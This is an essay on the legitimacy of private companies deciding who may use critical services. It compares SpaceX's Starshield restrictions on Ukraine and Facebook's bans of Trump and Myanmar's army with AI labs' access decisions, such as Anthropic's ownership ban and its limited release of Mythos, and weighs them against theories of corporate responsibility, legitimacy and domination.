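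Full speed returned on 24 October. Musk then wrote "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine’s satellite links on Saturday morning*) and accused Ukraine of using the civilian system for lethal attacks. He still maintained that Starshield was the government's business. But according to a senators' letter released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions under its own terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the decision was the company's. Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic partly because it might disable a military system in wartime.

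These accounts may be compatible. Someone in the White House could have asked for the limit and Musk could have agreed, or Musk could have acted first and the White House could have told the Pentagon. Either way, the contract fell short of what its defenders might have hoped. If SpaceX acted alone, three years of government money had not given the government control. If the White House gave the order, the government used its control against the people the service was for. In a letter to the White House, House members from Silicon Valley called both possibilities alarming (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

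On 12 November Ukraine reported new disruptions. In *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, Katola (2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX insisted "There has been no change". Zelensky said that the company had blamed a technical problem and that he did not believe that explanation.

Congress has more leverage over SpaceX than Ukraine does. In October senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and in November some of them asked Musk to preserve his records. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to take over the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, threatened to withhold money for SpaceX systems until someone explained who had ordered the slowdown (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*). By 6 December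 nobody had explained this, and two Republican congressmen had joined the scrutiny. One wanted to question Musk and Hegseth together, and the other raised the possibility of a Pentagon-owned satellite network (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny*).

SpaceX operates the satellites behind Starshield, so even a customer with a contract depends on the company to keep honouring it. A government with its own network would not have this problem. The Pentagon is in a stronger position with the copies of Claude on its classified systems, because Anthropic cannot reach or alter them. But a government that uses a model on the lab's own servers, whatever the terms of its contract, depends on the lab much as Ukraine's drone pilots depended on SpaceX.

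America's allies have drawn a similar conclusion and want their own satellites, Tucker and Lawrence report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026). Ukraine cannot wait for those satellites. Its Starshield agreement with the US government expires in mid-2027, according to *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Denys Sienik, the head of Ukraine's embassy in Washington, said in November that Kyiv had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX what happened in October. "Nobody provided answers," he said, and he asked to start negotiating the next contract.

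## Social media bans on Donald Trump and Myanmar's army

Facebook's users can sometimes appeal against the company's decisions, whereas Ukraine had nobody to appeal to when SpaceX refused it coverage. In early 2021 Facebook removed US President Donald Trump and the army that had just seized power in Myanmar. Removing a person or organisation from an online service is called *deplatforming*. Facebook published its reasons both times, and in Trump's case it also asked a panel of outsiders to judge the decision.

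### How a platform removes someone

Anyone who opens a Facebook or Instagram account agrees to terms of service and to rules about what people may post, which Facebook calls its Community Standards. Software and paid reviewers look for posts that break these rules. A user who breaks a rule loses the post and may get a *strike*. Repeated or serious violations can lead to a temporary block or the loss of the account. In 2021 some prominent accounts had extra protection under a system called *cross-check*, in which staff reviewed their posts a second time before deciding that they broke the rules.

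Users who think the company has made a mistake can ask it to look again. If it refuses, they can take some kinds of decision to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Facebook set up in 2020. Few complaints get that far. According to The Star's *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts on Facebook* (2026), users who said that AI had deleted their accounts by mistake then had to rely on AI to get them back. (Facebook's parent company has called itself Meta since October 2021.)

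No law required either ban. American law mostly leaves such choices to the company, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that remove material in "good faith" (Miller and Madhani, 2025, *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit over its suspension*). In Myanmar's case, American sanctions in February 2021 covered some commanders and companies but not the army as an institution.

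### The posts of 6 January

On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes that made Joe Biden president. At 4:21pm, during the riot, Trump posted a one-minute video telling the rioters to go home. In it he repeated that the election had been stolen and added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later. At 6:07pm he wrote that "great patriots" had lost a landslide victory, and ended with "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed that post within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours.

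Facebook based the block on its rule about dangerous individuals and organisations, which forbids praise for people taking part in violent events that it has designated. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", and for at least the two weeks until Biden had taken office. Facebook's published penalties included fixed-length suspensions and permanent removal, but not indefinite suspensions. Trump also had little warning that he might lose his account. Facebook had removed five earlier posts from his page for breaking its rules, but had given him only one strike.

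### Merkel's objection

Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor and one of Trump's fiercest critics in Western Europe, accepted that platforms could flag his false claims but objected to private companies closing an elected president's account, her spokesman said in DW's *Merkel calls Trump Twitter ban 'problematic'* (2021). Free speech could be limited only "by law and within the framework defined by the legislature", *“Problematic”: Trump’s Twitter ban prompts outcry over tech companies’ power* (Jennen and Nussbaum, 2021) reported. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said regulation was the job of the state, not a "digital oligarchy". The Washington Times (2021) reported that Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny also objected.

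Merkel objected to the platforms' authority to ban Trump, so showing that his posts were dangerous would not have answered her. Her alternative, legislation, works better in Germany than in the United States. The First Amendment would probably have stopped Congress from passing a law to silence a politician for praising rioters, so if platforms could not decide such a case either, nobody in the United States could.

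European legislators had more freedom to act. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and requires the larger ones to offer an internal appeal and accept outside dispute settlement. But platforms still write most of their own rules. DW reported that polls showed broad support for Trump's suspension, so the German public seems to have been less troubled by it than the chancellor was.

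### The Oversight Board sends the decision back

Facebook referred the case to the Board on 21 January. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, promised that nobody there, including its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could overrule the result (Clegg, 2021, *Referring Former President Trump’s Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board*). More than 9,600 members of the public sent comments, all but about 280 from the United States and Canada.

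In a statement to the Board, Trump's representatives argued that both posts had called for peace, and that Facebook had invented a rule about peaceful transfers of power after the event. They also asked the Board to defer to American law. The Board declined because the First Amendment does not bind private companies. Facebook had publicly committed to UN principles on business and human rights, so the Board used a test from international law on free expression. Under that test, a restriction must rest on a clear and accessible rule, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

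The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, published in May 2021, upheld the restrictions of 6 and 7 January. The Board thought Facebook's rule against praising violence was vague in general but clear enough during a riot, and it accepted protecting public order as a legitimate aim. To judge whether the restrictions were proportionate, it considered factors including Trump's office, how soon harm might follow, and his reach of at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram. It called his appeals for calm "seemingly perfunctory" and thought they did too little to reduce the danger.

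The length of the suspension failed the same test. Facebook had published no criteria for imposing an indefinite suspension or for ending one, and the Board objected to this "indeterminate and standardless penalty". Facebook had hoped the Board would settle the matter, but the Board accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities and gave it six months to choose a proper penalty itself. Leaving the choice to Facebook was probably the best thing in the ruling, because executives can blame an outside reviewer for the outcome if the reviewer makes the hard choices for them.

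The Board had incomplete evidence because Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and answered two only in part. These included questions about whether the platform's design had helped to spread Trump's claims about the election and whether politicians had contacted the company about his suspension. Without those answers, the Board found it difficult to say whether milder measures taken earlier would have been enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had asked the Board to wait for an independent study of Facebook's design, but the institute's director still called the ruling "thoughtful and persuasive".

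### Two years, then $25 million

In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years from 7 January, after which experts would assess whether the danger had passed. It also published its strike system and promised to carry out 15 of the Oversight Board's 19 recommendations in full (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). A writer for Lawfare called the detailed response "largely milquetoast". The Board had asked Facebook to examine its own part in the events of 6 January, but Facebook answered that this was a job for elected officials (Tech Policy Press, *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6*).

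Meta let Trump back onto Facebook and Instagram in early 2023. Clegg wrote that the risk to public safety "has sufficiently receded", as quoted by Michigan Public (2023). If Trump broke the rules again, Meta would suspend him for one month to two years, according to DW's *Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts to be restored* (2023). Meta dropped these special penalties in July 2024, during the presidential campaign.

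Trump's 2021 censorship lawsuit against Meta had poor prospects. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed his similar case against Twitter because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. After Trump won the presidency again in November 2024, Zuckerberg visited him in Florida. Trump brought up the lawsuit over dinner, Miller and Madhani report, and two months of negotiations followed. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million, including $22 million for his presidential library, without admitting wrongdoing. Trump signed the agreement in the Oval Office (Benton Institute's *Meta to Pay $25 Million to Settle 2021 Trump Lawsuit*). Google later paid $24.5 million to end a parallel suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit*.

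These payments are not evidence that the suspensions were wrong. No court had found that they were, and the plaintiff now ran the government that regulates both companies. Meta did answer to someone who could penalise it, but the penalty had more to do with Trump's power than with the merits of the decision, and an ordinary user with the same legal arguments would have got nothing.

### The ban on Myanmar's army

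For about half of Myanmar's people, Facebook was more or less the whole internet. In the years before 2017 the army used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. A campaign of murder, rape and arson followed, which the UN said the army had carried out with "genocidal intent" (TIME, *Facebook's Ban of Myanmar's Military Will Be a Test*, 2021). In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military-linked people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, but not the army itself. Later that year it published a review it had commissioned from the non-profit BSR, and accepted the conclusion that it had not been doing enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence (Warofka, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, 2018).

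On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. Facebook first reduced the spread of posts from military pages that kept publishing misinformation. On 24 February it banned the army and army-controlled state bodies and media from Facebook and Instagram, and stopped army-linked companies from advertising there. Facebook (2021) cited the army's record of atrocities, its violations of the platform's rules before and since the coup, and the greater danger now that the army governed unchecked. It exempted ministries that provided essential services, such as health and education.

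In December Facebook also removed the pages of businesses that the army controlled. It identified them using a list that UN investigators had published in 2019. The United States had by then imposed sanctions on the army's two main holding companies, so the law may have required some of these removals.

Facebook said the February bans would last "indefinitely" and did not explain what the army would have to do to return. Ten weeks later the Oversight Board rejected the same kind of penalty for Trump. The Board does not appear to have reviewed the ban on the army.

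### Did Facebook choose a government for Myanmar?

*Facebook's Tatmadaw Ban Policy* (Rio, 2023) describes the ban on the Tatmadaw, as Myanmar's armed forces are known in Burmese, as the first social media policy that expressly provided for removing state-owned accounts. The ban first covered bodies the army had long run, such as the defence ministry. Within weeks Facebook extended it to the information ministry and state media, which civilians had controlled before the coup, and it later added the election commission.

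Other measures also looked like a refusal to recognise the new rulers. Facebook stopped taking removal requests from Myanmar's government agencies through the channel it reserves for authorities. It removed claims of widespread fraud in the November election, which were the army's excuse for the coup, and gave extra protection to the accounts of deposed politicians. Thinzar Shunlei Yi, an activist, told TIME, "It's like Facebook agrees with us."

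But Facebook did not simply adopt the deposed government's view of who was legitimate. It left the foreign ministry's page up, although Rio says the ministry was openly spreading harmful propaganda. It also kept its ban on the Arakan Army, one of four ethnic armed groups it had designated as dangerous (Facebook, 2019), even though by May 2021 neither the junta nor the elected government in exile still classed the group as terrorist, according to DT Next (2021). Facebook also could not give either side the benefits of diplomatic recognition, such as embassies or a seat at the United Nations. UN members put off deciding which side represented Myanmar.

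Facebook decided who could speak to the public through the state's own pages, and it would have done so even by doing nothing. If it had left the information ministry's page alone, whoever held the passwords would have had its audience. Some civil servants understood this and locked the junta out themselves. A platform has no neutral option in such a case, but Facebook could still have published a general rule for coups before one happened.

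Critics condemned Facebook for not acting against the army before 2018, and they kept criticising it after it acted. A Just Security article blamed unclear and inconsistent bans in 2018 for letting the army open new pages, some of which played a prominent part in the coup. In June 2021, *Facebook Algorithm Promoted Posts Supporting Myanmar's Military* (Perrigo) reported that Facebook was still promoting pages that shared the army's propaganda. These criticisms are consistent with a general unease about corporate power, because Facebook had already helped the army to reach people and so had a duty to deal with the results that a company new to Myanmar would not have had.

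Facebook's motives for banning the army are harder to judge. The junta had ordered internet providers to block Facebook three weeks before the ban, so the company had less to lose by offending it. Facebook gave in to government demands in Turkey and Vietnam, where it still had access to protect, blocking a Kurdish group's page in Turkey and restricting criticism in Vietnam. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told TIME that outsiders cannot tell whether human rights or business considerations weigh more in such decisions.

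Five years later, in a May 2026 report, the group Human Rights Myanmar found that the major platforms had failed to protect independent media during the junta's 2025–26 elections, according to Burma News International's *Report says digital platforms failed Myanmar independent media during junta elections*.

### Who appoints and pays the Board

Facebook (now Meta) chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to select the other early members. The trustees who manage the Board's money formally appoint members. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for ruling against Meta. Users and the company can both submit cases, and the Board decides which to hear. It hears a few dozen a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals.

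Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts and accounts. It must also reply to the Board's policy recommendations, but may reject them. Between 2020 and 2025, the Board made over 300 recommendations and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a respectable record, although a clearer help page counts as much as a major policy change in that figure.

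The Board has continued to criticise Meta. In June 2026 it said that the way Meta bans accounts raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In September it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and called the company's rules on such videos fundamentally inadequate (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). A month later the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta's handling of posts about Brazil's election and of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement against Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics alleged suppression (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

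The Board's most obvious weakness is its funding. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back, which protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but the trust eventually needs more. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 it added $13 million after considering whether to abandon the project, according to Social Media Today. Governments also pay the judges who rule against them, as the Board's defenders can point out, but a government cannot usually close its courts by declining to renew a grant.

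The Board also has little control over Meta's biggest decisions. In January 2025, shortly before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. The Board had no power to stop this, and in April it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily. The Board has had more influence on smaller matters, such as the strike system, which Meta now explains to Facebook's users partly because the Board asked it to in Trump's case.

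### What *Moody v. NetChoice* protects

In 2021, Florida and Texas responded to bans like Trump's with laws against them. Florida's law barred large platforms from banning candidates for office, and Texas's barred them from removing posts for the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

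Justice Elena Kagan still gave those courts firm guidance in her majority opinion. She wrote that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce what it thinks is a better balance of opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dismissed this guidance as non-binding. Kagan limited it to services like Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and left open how the First Amendment applies to other services, such as direct messages and online payments.

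A lab could use Kagan's reasoning to defend what it trains a model to write or refuse to write, since those choices shape an expressive product. That reasoning gives much less support to a refusal to sell. Anthropic turns away the Chinese-owned hotel in Singapore regardless of what its staff might type, so the company is not choosing which words to carry. It could argue that its ban expresses support for democracy, but American courts have been wary of treating commercial refusals as speech. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law against boycotts of Israel by government contractors, reasoning that a decision not to buy something is not expressive in itself. If Congress required labs to serve every lawful customer, *Moody* would probably be a weaker obstacle to that requirement than it is to Florida's law.

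### From posts to models

The Board's test is still useful for judging a lab's restrictions. Anthropic gave reasons for its ownership ban but did not define "control", which would count against it on clarity. The hotel could reasonably ask whether a milder measure, such as access with closer monitoring, would be enough. Like Trump's first penalty, the ban has no end date, and Anthropic has not said what would lead it to lift the ban. Facebook did one thing better in Myanmar, because it used someone else's public list to decide which companies the army controlled.

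The hotel also has no equivalent of the Oversight Board to appeal to, although people have proposed one for labs. Such a body would have a harder job than Meta's board, which could read Trump's two posts and decide whether they broke a rule. A lab that withholds a model has to guess what a customer will do with it, and if it guesses wrong, it cannot undo the damage by deleting something. That is a reason to let a lab act more cautiously, and on weaker evidence, than a platform dealing with a politician's posts. The reason is much stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that answers hotel guests' emails.

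Facebook also acted against Trump and the army because of their actions. Even its ban on the army's businesses was based on evidence that those businesses funded the violence. The Board could therefore consider how serious a violation was and whether the penalty was proportionate. The hotel has committed no violation for a reviewer to assess, and there is nothing it could promise to stop doing.

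## Arguments for and against a lab's right to decide

A Chinese-owned hotel in Singapore that Anthropic bars from using Claude has broken no rule. Unlike Trump, it cannot object that its penalty was too long or too vague, so it has to argue that Anthropic had no right to exclude it at all. Labs can respond by citing their property rights, a duty not to contribute to harm, or their knowledge of their own models. Each argument justifies some refusals much better than others.

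### Ownership and free contract

The argument from ownership is the simplest:

1. A company may decide, within the law, who uses its servers and whom it contracts with.
2. Refusing to deal with people leaves them no worse off than if the company did not exist.
3. A decision that leaves nobody worse off in this sense needs no public mandate.

The second premise holds for a hotel that never used Claude, but not for customers who rely on a service, because they would have made other arrangements if the supplier had not existed. Nayara lost its email and proper access to its own data. If Reuters is right about Kherson, Ukrainian soldiers lost contact during an advance they had planned around Starlink. A company may still be entitled to stop serving such customers, but they can reasonably demand notice.

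The third premise is doubtful when nobody else sells the product. After Mölnlycke stopped exporting to Iran, children there with epidermolysis bullosa were no worse off than if the company had never made bandages, but that does very little to excuse what happened to them. AI customers usually have alternatives. A hotel that wants help with bookings can buy it from another lab or download a Chinese model, though a bank that wanted Mythos in April 2026 briefly had no equivalent.

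Even where the argument from ownership succeeds, it proves less than labs sometimes claim. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules for others and penalizing disobedience. Ownership alone gives a lab no such right over people who have not accepted its terms, and the lab can claim only that it would rather not sell to them. Customers who have accepted the terms, like members of a club, have a reason to follow even a bad rule because they agreed to it. A Chinese company that accepted Anthropic's terms while hiding its ownership therefore did something wrong even if the ban is foolish.

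### The duty not to contribute to harm

A company that knows its product is helping someone violate people's rights should stop, even if no law requires it to. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) officially endorse this idea. Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations protecting human rights". The principles create no new obligations in international law, but if they are right, a company does not overstep its role merely by restricting access more than the law requires.

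According to the UNGP Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a company facing a national law that conflicts with human rights standards should look for ways to honour the standards without breaking that law.

Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 fits the principles well. Under Principle 19, a company that contributes to an abuse should stop, while one whose product is only linked to the abuse through a customer should use whatever influence it has over that customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Microsoft was storing the recordings, which looks like a contribution once it knew what they were. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans also fits, since privacy is an internationally recognised right.

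The ownership ban fits poorly with the principles. Companies are supposed to look for specific effects on specific people, and Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". Having a Chinese majority shareholder is not an abuse, and Anthropic has not connected the hotel with any abuse. The principles would support dropping a firm that makes censorship software, after some investigation, but not every firm with the same kind of parent company.

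They can also count against a refusal. A company's "activities" include its omissions, and before it ends a relationship it should consider whether leaving would harm people's rights. Mölnlycke's patients are one example. Iranians who lose an American service and have to use one that their government can monitor are another. So a lab that cites human rights when it cuts off a country should first find out how the cutoff would affect dissidents there.

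### Knowing the risks before legislators do

The argument from knowledge is that a lab learns what a new model can do months before anyone else does, and legislators need much longer to write a rule. Some of the harm that could happen in the meantime, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals, would be irreversible. On this view, the lab should decide who gets the model until that rule is in place.

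Segal accepts the factual part of this argument. He writes that insight into the models' strengths and weaknesses lies mainly inside the labs, and that governments may be unprepared for dramatic advances. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos about two months before the President set up even a voluntary process for such models.

But a lab's special knowledge is about its model. The lab has no particular insight into whether a hotel's parent company takes orders from Chinese intelligence, or how Beijing will respond to a ban. American intelligence agencies presumably know more about both. The argument therefore supports holding back Mythos much better than it supports the ownership ban.

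Knowing more than other people doesn't entitle anyone to decide for them. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish between authority based on expertise and the authority to decide on other people's behalf, which someone has to confer. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient but still needs the patient's consent.

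The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company concedes the central premise of the case for state control when it calls its own model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic can accept this without contradiction, since Amodei has argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But then Anthropic's knowledge of its model justifies letting the company decide only until the government is ready to do so.

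### Standards for experts whom nobody elected

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, proposed standards for judging whether the power of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which no electorate chooses, is justified. Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. Labs are a harder case because private investors set them up, whereas states create and join the WTO. The standards are still a reasonable way to judge whether expertise gives a lab a claim to decide. An institution doesn't have to fully meet every standard, but its claim gets stronger as it meets more of them.

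*Minimal moral acceptability* means not persisting in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. No refusal by an AI lab in these cases has come close to such an injustice. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must do something because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. European banks would have benefited from access to Mythos, but that doesn't mean Anthropic owed it to them.

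An institution offers *comparative benefit* if no available alternative would achieve the same thing significantly better. Project Glasswing did well by this standard at first, because its partners found thousands of serious flaws when no government had a process for sharing such a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build the most advanced models together. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or one country. But he expects such institutions to take years or decades, and Buchanan and Keohane only count alternatives that are feasible without excessive transition costs. The ownership ban has a weaker claim to comparative benefit, because nobody has shown how much copying it prevented.

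*Integrity* means that an institution's conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, doubts that labs' voluntary principles survive commercial pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in 2024, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads. That looks more like a change of mind than a broken promise, but it shows how easily a lab can revise a principle that only it enforces. Anthropic has kept its ownership ban at some cost and tried to close the accounts of companies that evaded it. Its reported inconsistency over Russian and Chinese passports counts against it, though not on the scale of Buchanan and Keohane's example, the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, in which more than half the participating companies paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges.

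Buchanan and Keohane point out that powerful institutions usually have some accountability, but often to the wrong people. The World Bank traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which did not guarantee that the people its rules affected would be heard. Anthropic answers to its investors, its paying customers and, as became clear in June 2026, the Commerce Department, but not to a hospital in Porto that wants Mythos.

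*Broad transparency* gives outsiders enough information to challenge an institution's standards as well as its particular decisions. The institution should publicly justify its more consequential policies and give critics a timely chance to respond. If it persistently withholds the necessary information, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate. Anthropic partly met these requirements by giving a rough criterion for new Mythos partners and reasons for the ownership ban, but it provided no procedure for outsiders to respond to either.

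They would also normally require the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The US government worked with Anthropic on the June expansion, which is a loose form of consent, but the European Commission had spent weeks asking for access.

Anthropic's expertise gave it a decent claim to decide who got access in April 2026, when the danger was new and no public body was ready to do so. Anthropic is weakest on accountability to outsiders, which it could improve without giving anyone a dangerous model.

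### Friedman's objection

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that executives should leave public goals alone because they work for the company's owners. An executive who gives up profits for a social purpose the owners did not choose is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are government functions, which democracies control through elections, legislatures and courts. The executive is therefore acting as a civil servant without having been chosen through any political process.

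Friedman expected the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for the political process. He wrote that people who make this argument have failed to persuade a majority and are "seeking to attain by undemocratic procedures what they cannot attain by democratic procedures".

The ownership ban fits this description closely. Anthropic gave up revenue to adopt a policy much like the one it wanted from the government, and kept it after the government had suspended its own narrower rule.

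The best reply comes from Friedman's own exceptions. He accepted that owners may want something other than money, that executives should respect "ethical custom" as well as the law, and that a sole proprietor may spend his own money as he likes. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anyone who has invested since September 2025 could have read about the ban first. So it is far from clear that the executives were spending the owners' money against their wishes. Friedman also suspected that much "social responsibility" is self-interest in disguise, and a ban that makes Claude harder to copy may well protect future profits.

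This reply satisfies the shareholders but not everyone else the policy affects. Friedman thought a proprietor's side effects on other people would usually be minor, because a proprietor rarely has monopoly power. Only a handful of labs make the best models, so their side effects may be larger. Even so, his argument offers the hotel little help, because in his ideal market all cooperation is voluntary, and Anthropic and the hotel are equally free to turn each other down.

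### Good reasons without authorisation

Abiri, a law professor, argues that anyone who governs people needs authorisation from a political community. Publishing reasons helps people understand a decision, but it doesn't authorise the person who made it. Nor does it create accountability. Abiri writes, "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs." So a lab that governs by its own published rules, however thoughtful, lacks democratic authority. Abiri was writing about Claude's constitution, the account of the model's intended values that Anthropic published in January 2026, but the argument also applies to decisions about access.

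Good results don't give a company the authority it lacks either, according to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). Social media made it much easier to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules. Courtlike bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board can improve how a company uses its power, but they cannot justify the company having that power.

Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI released on 25 May 2026, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). He wanted to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", as quoted by Fried. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation and agreed that developers alone cannot settle the ethical limits of their systems, because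 competition and money influence what they build.

A lab can reply that refusing to sell is not governing. Nobody expects a law firm to obtain a mandate before it turns down a client. Abiri's argument holds only if the lab's decisions govern people, which is more plausible when it sets values that shape millions of conversations than when it closes one account. It is also fairly plausible for Mythos, since Anthropic was choosing whose software got repaired first. The reply therefore works for ordinary refusals but weakens as more people depend on the outcome.

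There is some evidence that the public would choose differently from a lab, at least about how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. Their constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly 50% and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention this experiment. But the participants, all of them American, were choosing principles for a model's behaviour, not deciding who should have access to it or whether a company or a government should make that decision.

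### Power that depends on goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican tradition in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, thinks people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, which is a broader view of unfreedom than most people would give. A slave with a kindly master may never suffer any interference, but still has to keep the master happy because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this *domination*, which is being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it.

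By this argument, customers who depend on a lab's model are under the lab's power even if it treats them well, because it can cut them off whenever it likes and nothing forces it to consider their interests.

This explains a concern that Friedman and Abiri leave out. European politicians were alarmed to learn that customers could lose Fable 5 overnight on somebody else's decision. The loss itself lasted less than three weeks, and many European customers would presumably have accepted a short suspension for a proven security flaw. The Pentagon had a similar worry, that a supplier might withdraw Claude, although it had far more ways to protect itself.

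The usual reply is that declining to supply something isn't interference, but Pettit allowed for exceptions. In his view, a pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine is interfering with the customer. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how badly people need the product and whether they can get it elsewhere. It is weak for the hotel, which has other models to choose from, and very strong for Ukraine's drone pilots, who have no good substitute for SpaceX's satellites.

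Limits on discretion, such as published criteria and advance notice, would reduce domination, and a lab could adopt both while refusing exactly the same customers. Handing the decision to the US government would not end domination, because a European customer would then depend on the goodwill of the Commerce Department.

### Are labs becoming states?

Abiri and Pettit both treat a powerful company somewhat like a government. The political analyst Ian Bremmer goes further, describing a "technopolar" world in which technology companies rival states as geopolitical powers. In a passage that Segal quotes, he writes that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space.

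The political scientist Swati Srivastava has studied companies that once held sovereign powers. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites her work in noting that the British East India Company had a private army and a governing structure by the nineteenth century, and even collected taxes. Her example shows that a company can act as a state, but an AI lab lacks many of these powers. Anthropic can exclude the hotel, but it cannot compel the hotel to do anything or take a share of its income. The "tax" in Friedman's argument falls only on people who chose to invest in a company, buy from it or work for it, whereas the East India Company's subjects had no such choice.

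Labs also can't resist a direct order from their own government, as Anthropic's quick compliance with the June letter showed. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's contract terms, but that is different from defying an order.

Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that states still have the upper hand, in reply to the suggestion that companies and algorithms are the new sovereigns. She argues that states let private organisations into international rule-making and can push them out again. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, and it had earmarked nearly all of the money for projects it had selected. Developing countries led the effort to adopt rules limiting such influence. States can be much harsher at home. In 2021 China's crackdown on digital platforms wiped a trillion dollars off the market value of its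 technology companies.

Her argument is persuasive about private influence over public bodies, but less so about a lab's refusal to serve someone. Unlike a foundation, which must be invited to take part in the WHO's work, a lab can close an account on its own. A state that wants to reverse the refusal has to force the lab to provide service, and usually only the lab's home government can readily do that.

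The Cairo Review predicts that home governments will take more control of AI labs without owning them. In the American version, which it calls "soft nationalization", officials first see what the labs are building, then gain a say over who may use it, and later secure priority for the government's own needs. China already steers its AI companies through planning, registration rules and access to computing power, and has less reason to seize them. If these forecasts are right, labs will come to resemble defence contractors more than sovereigns.

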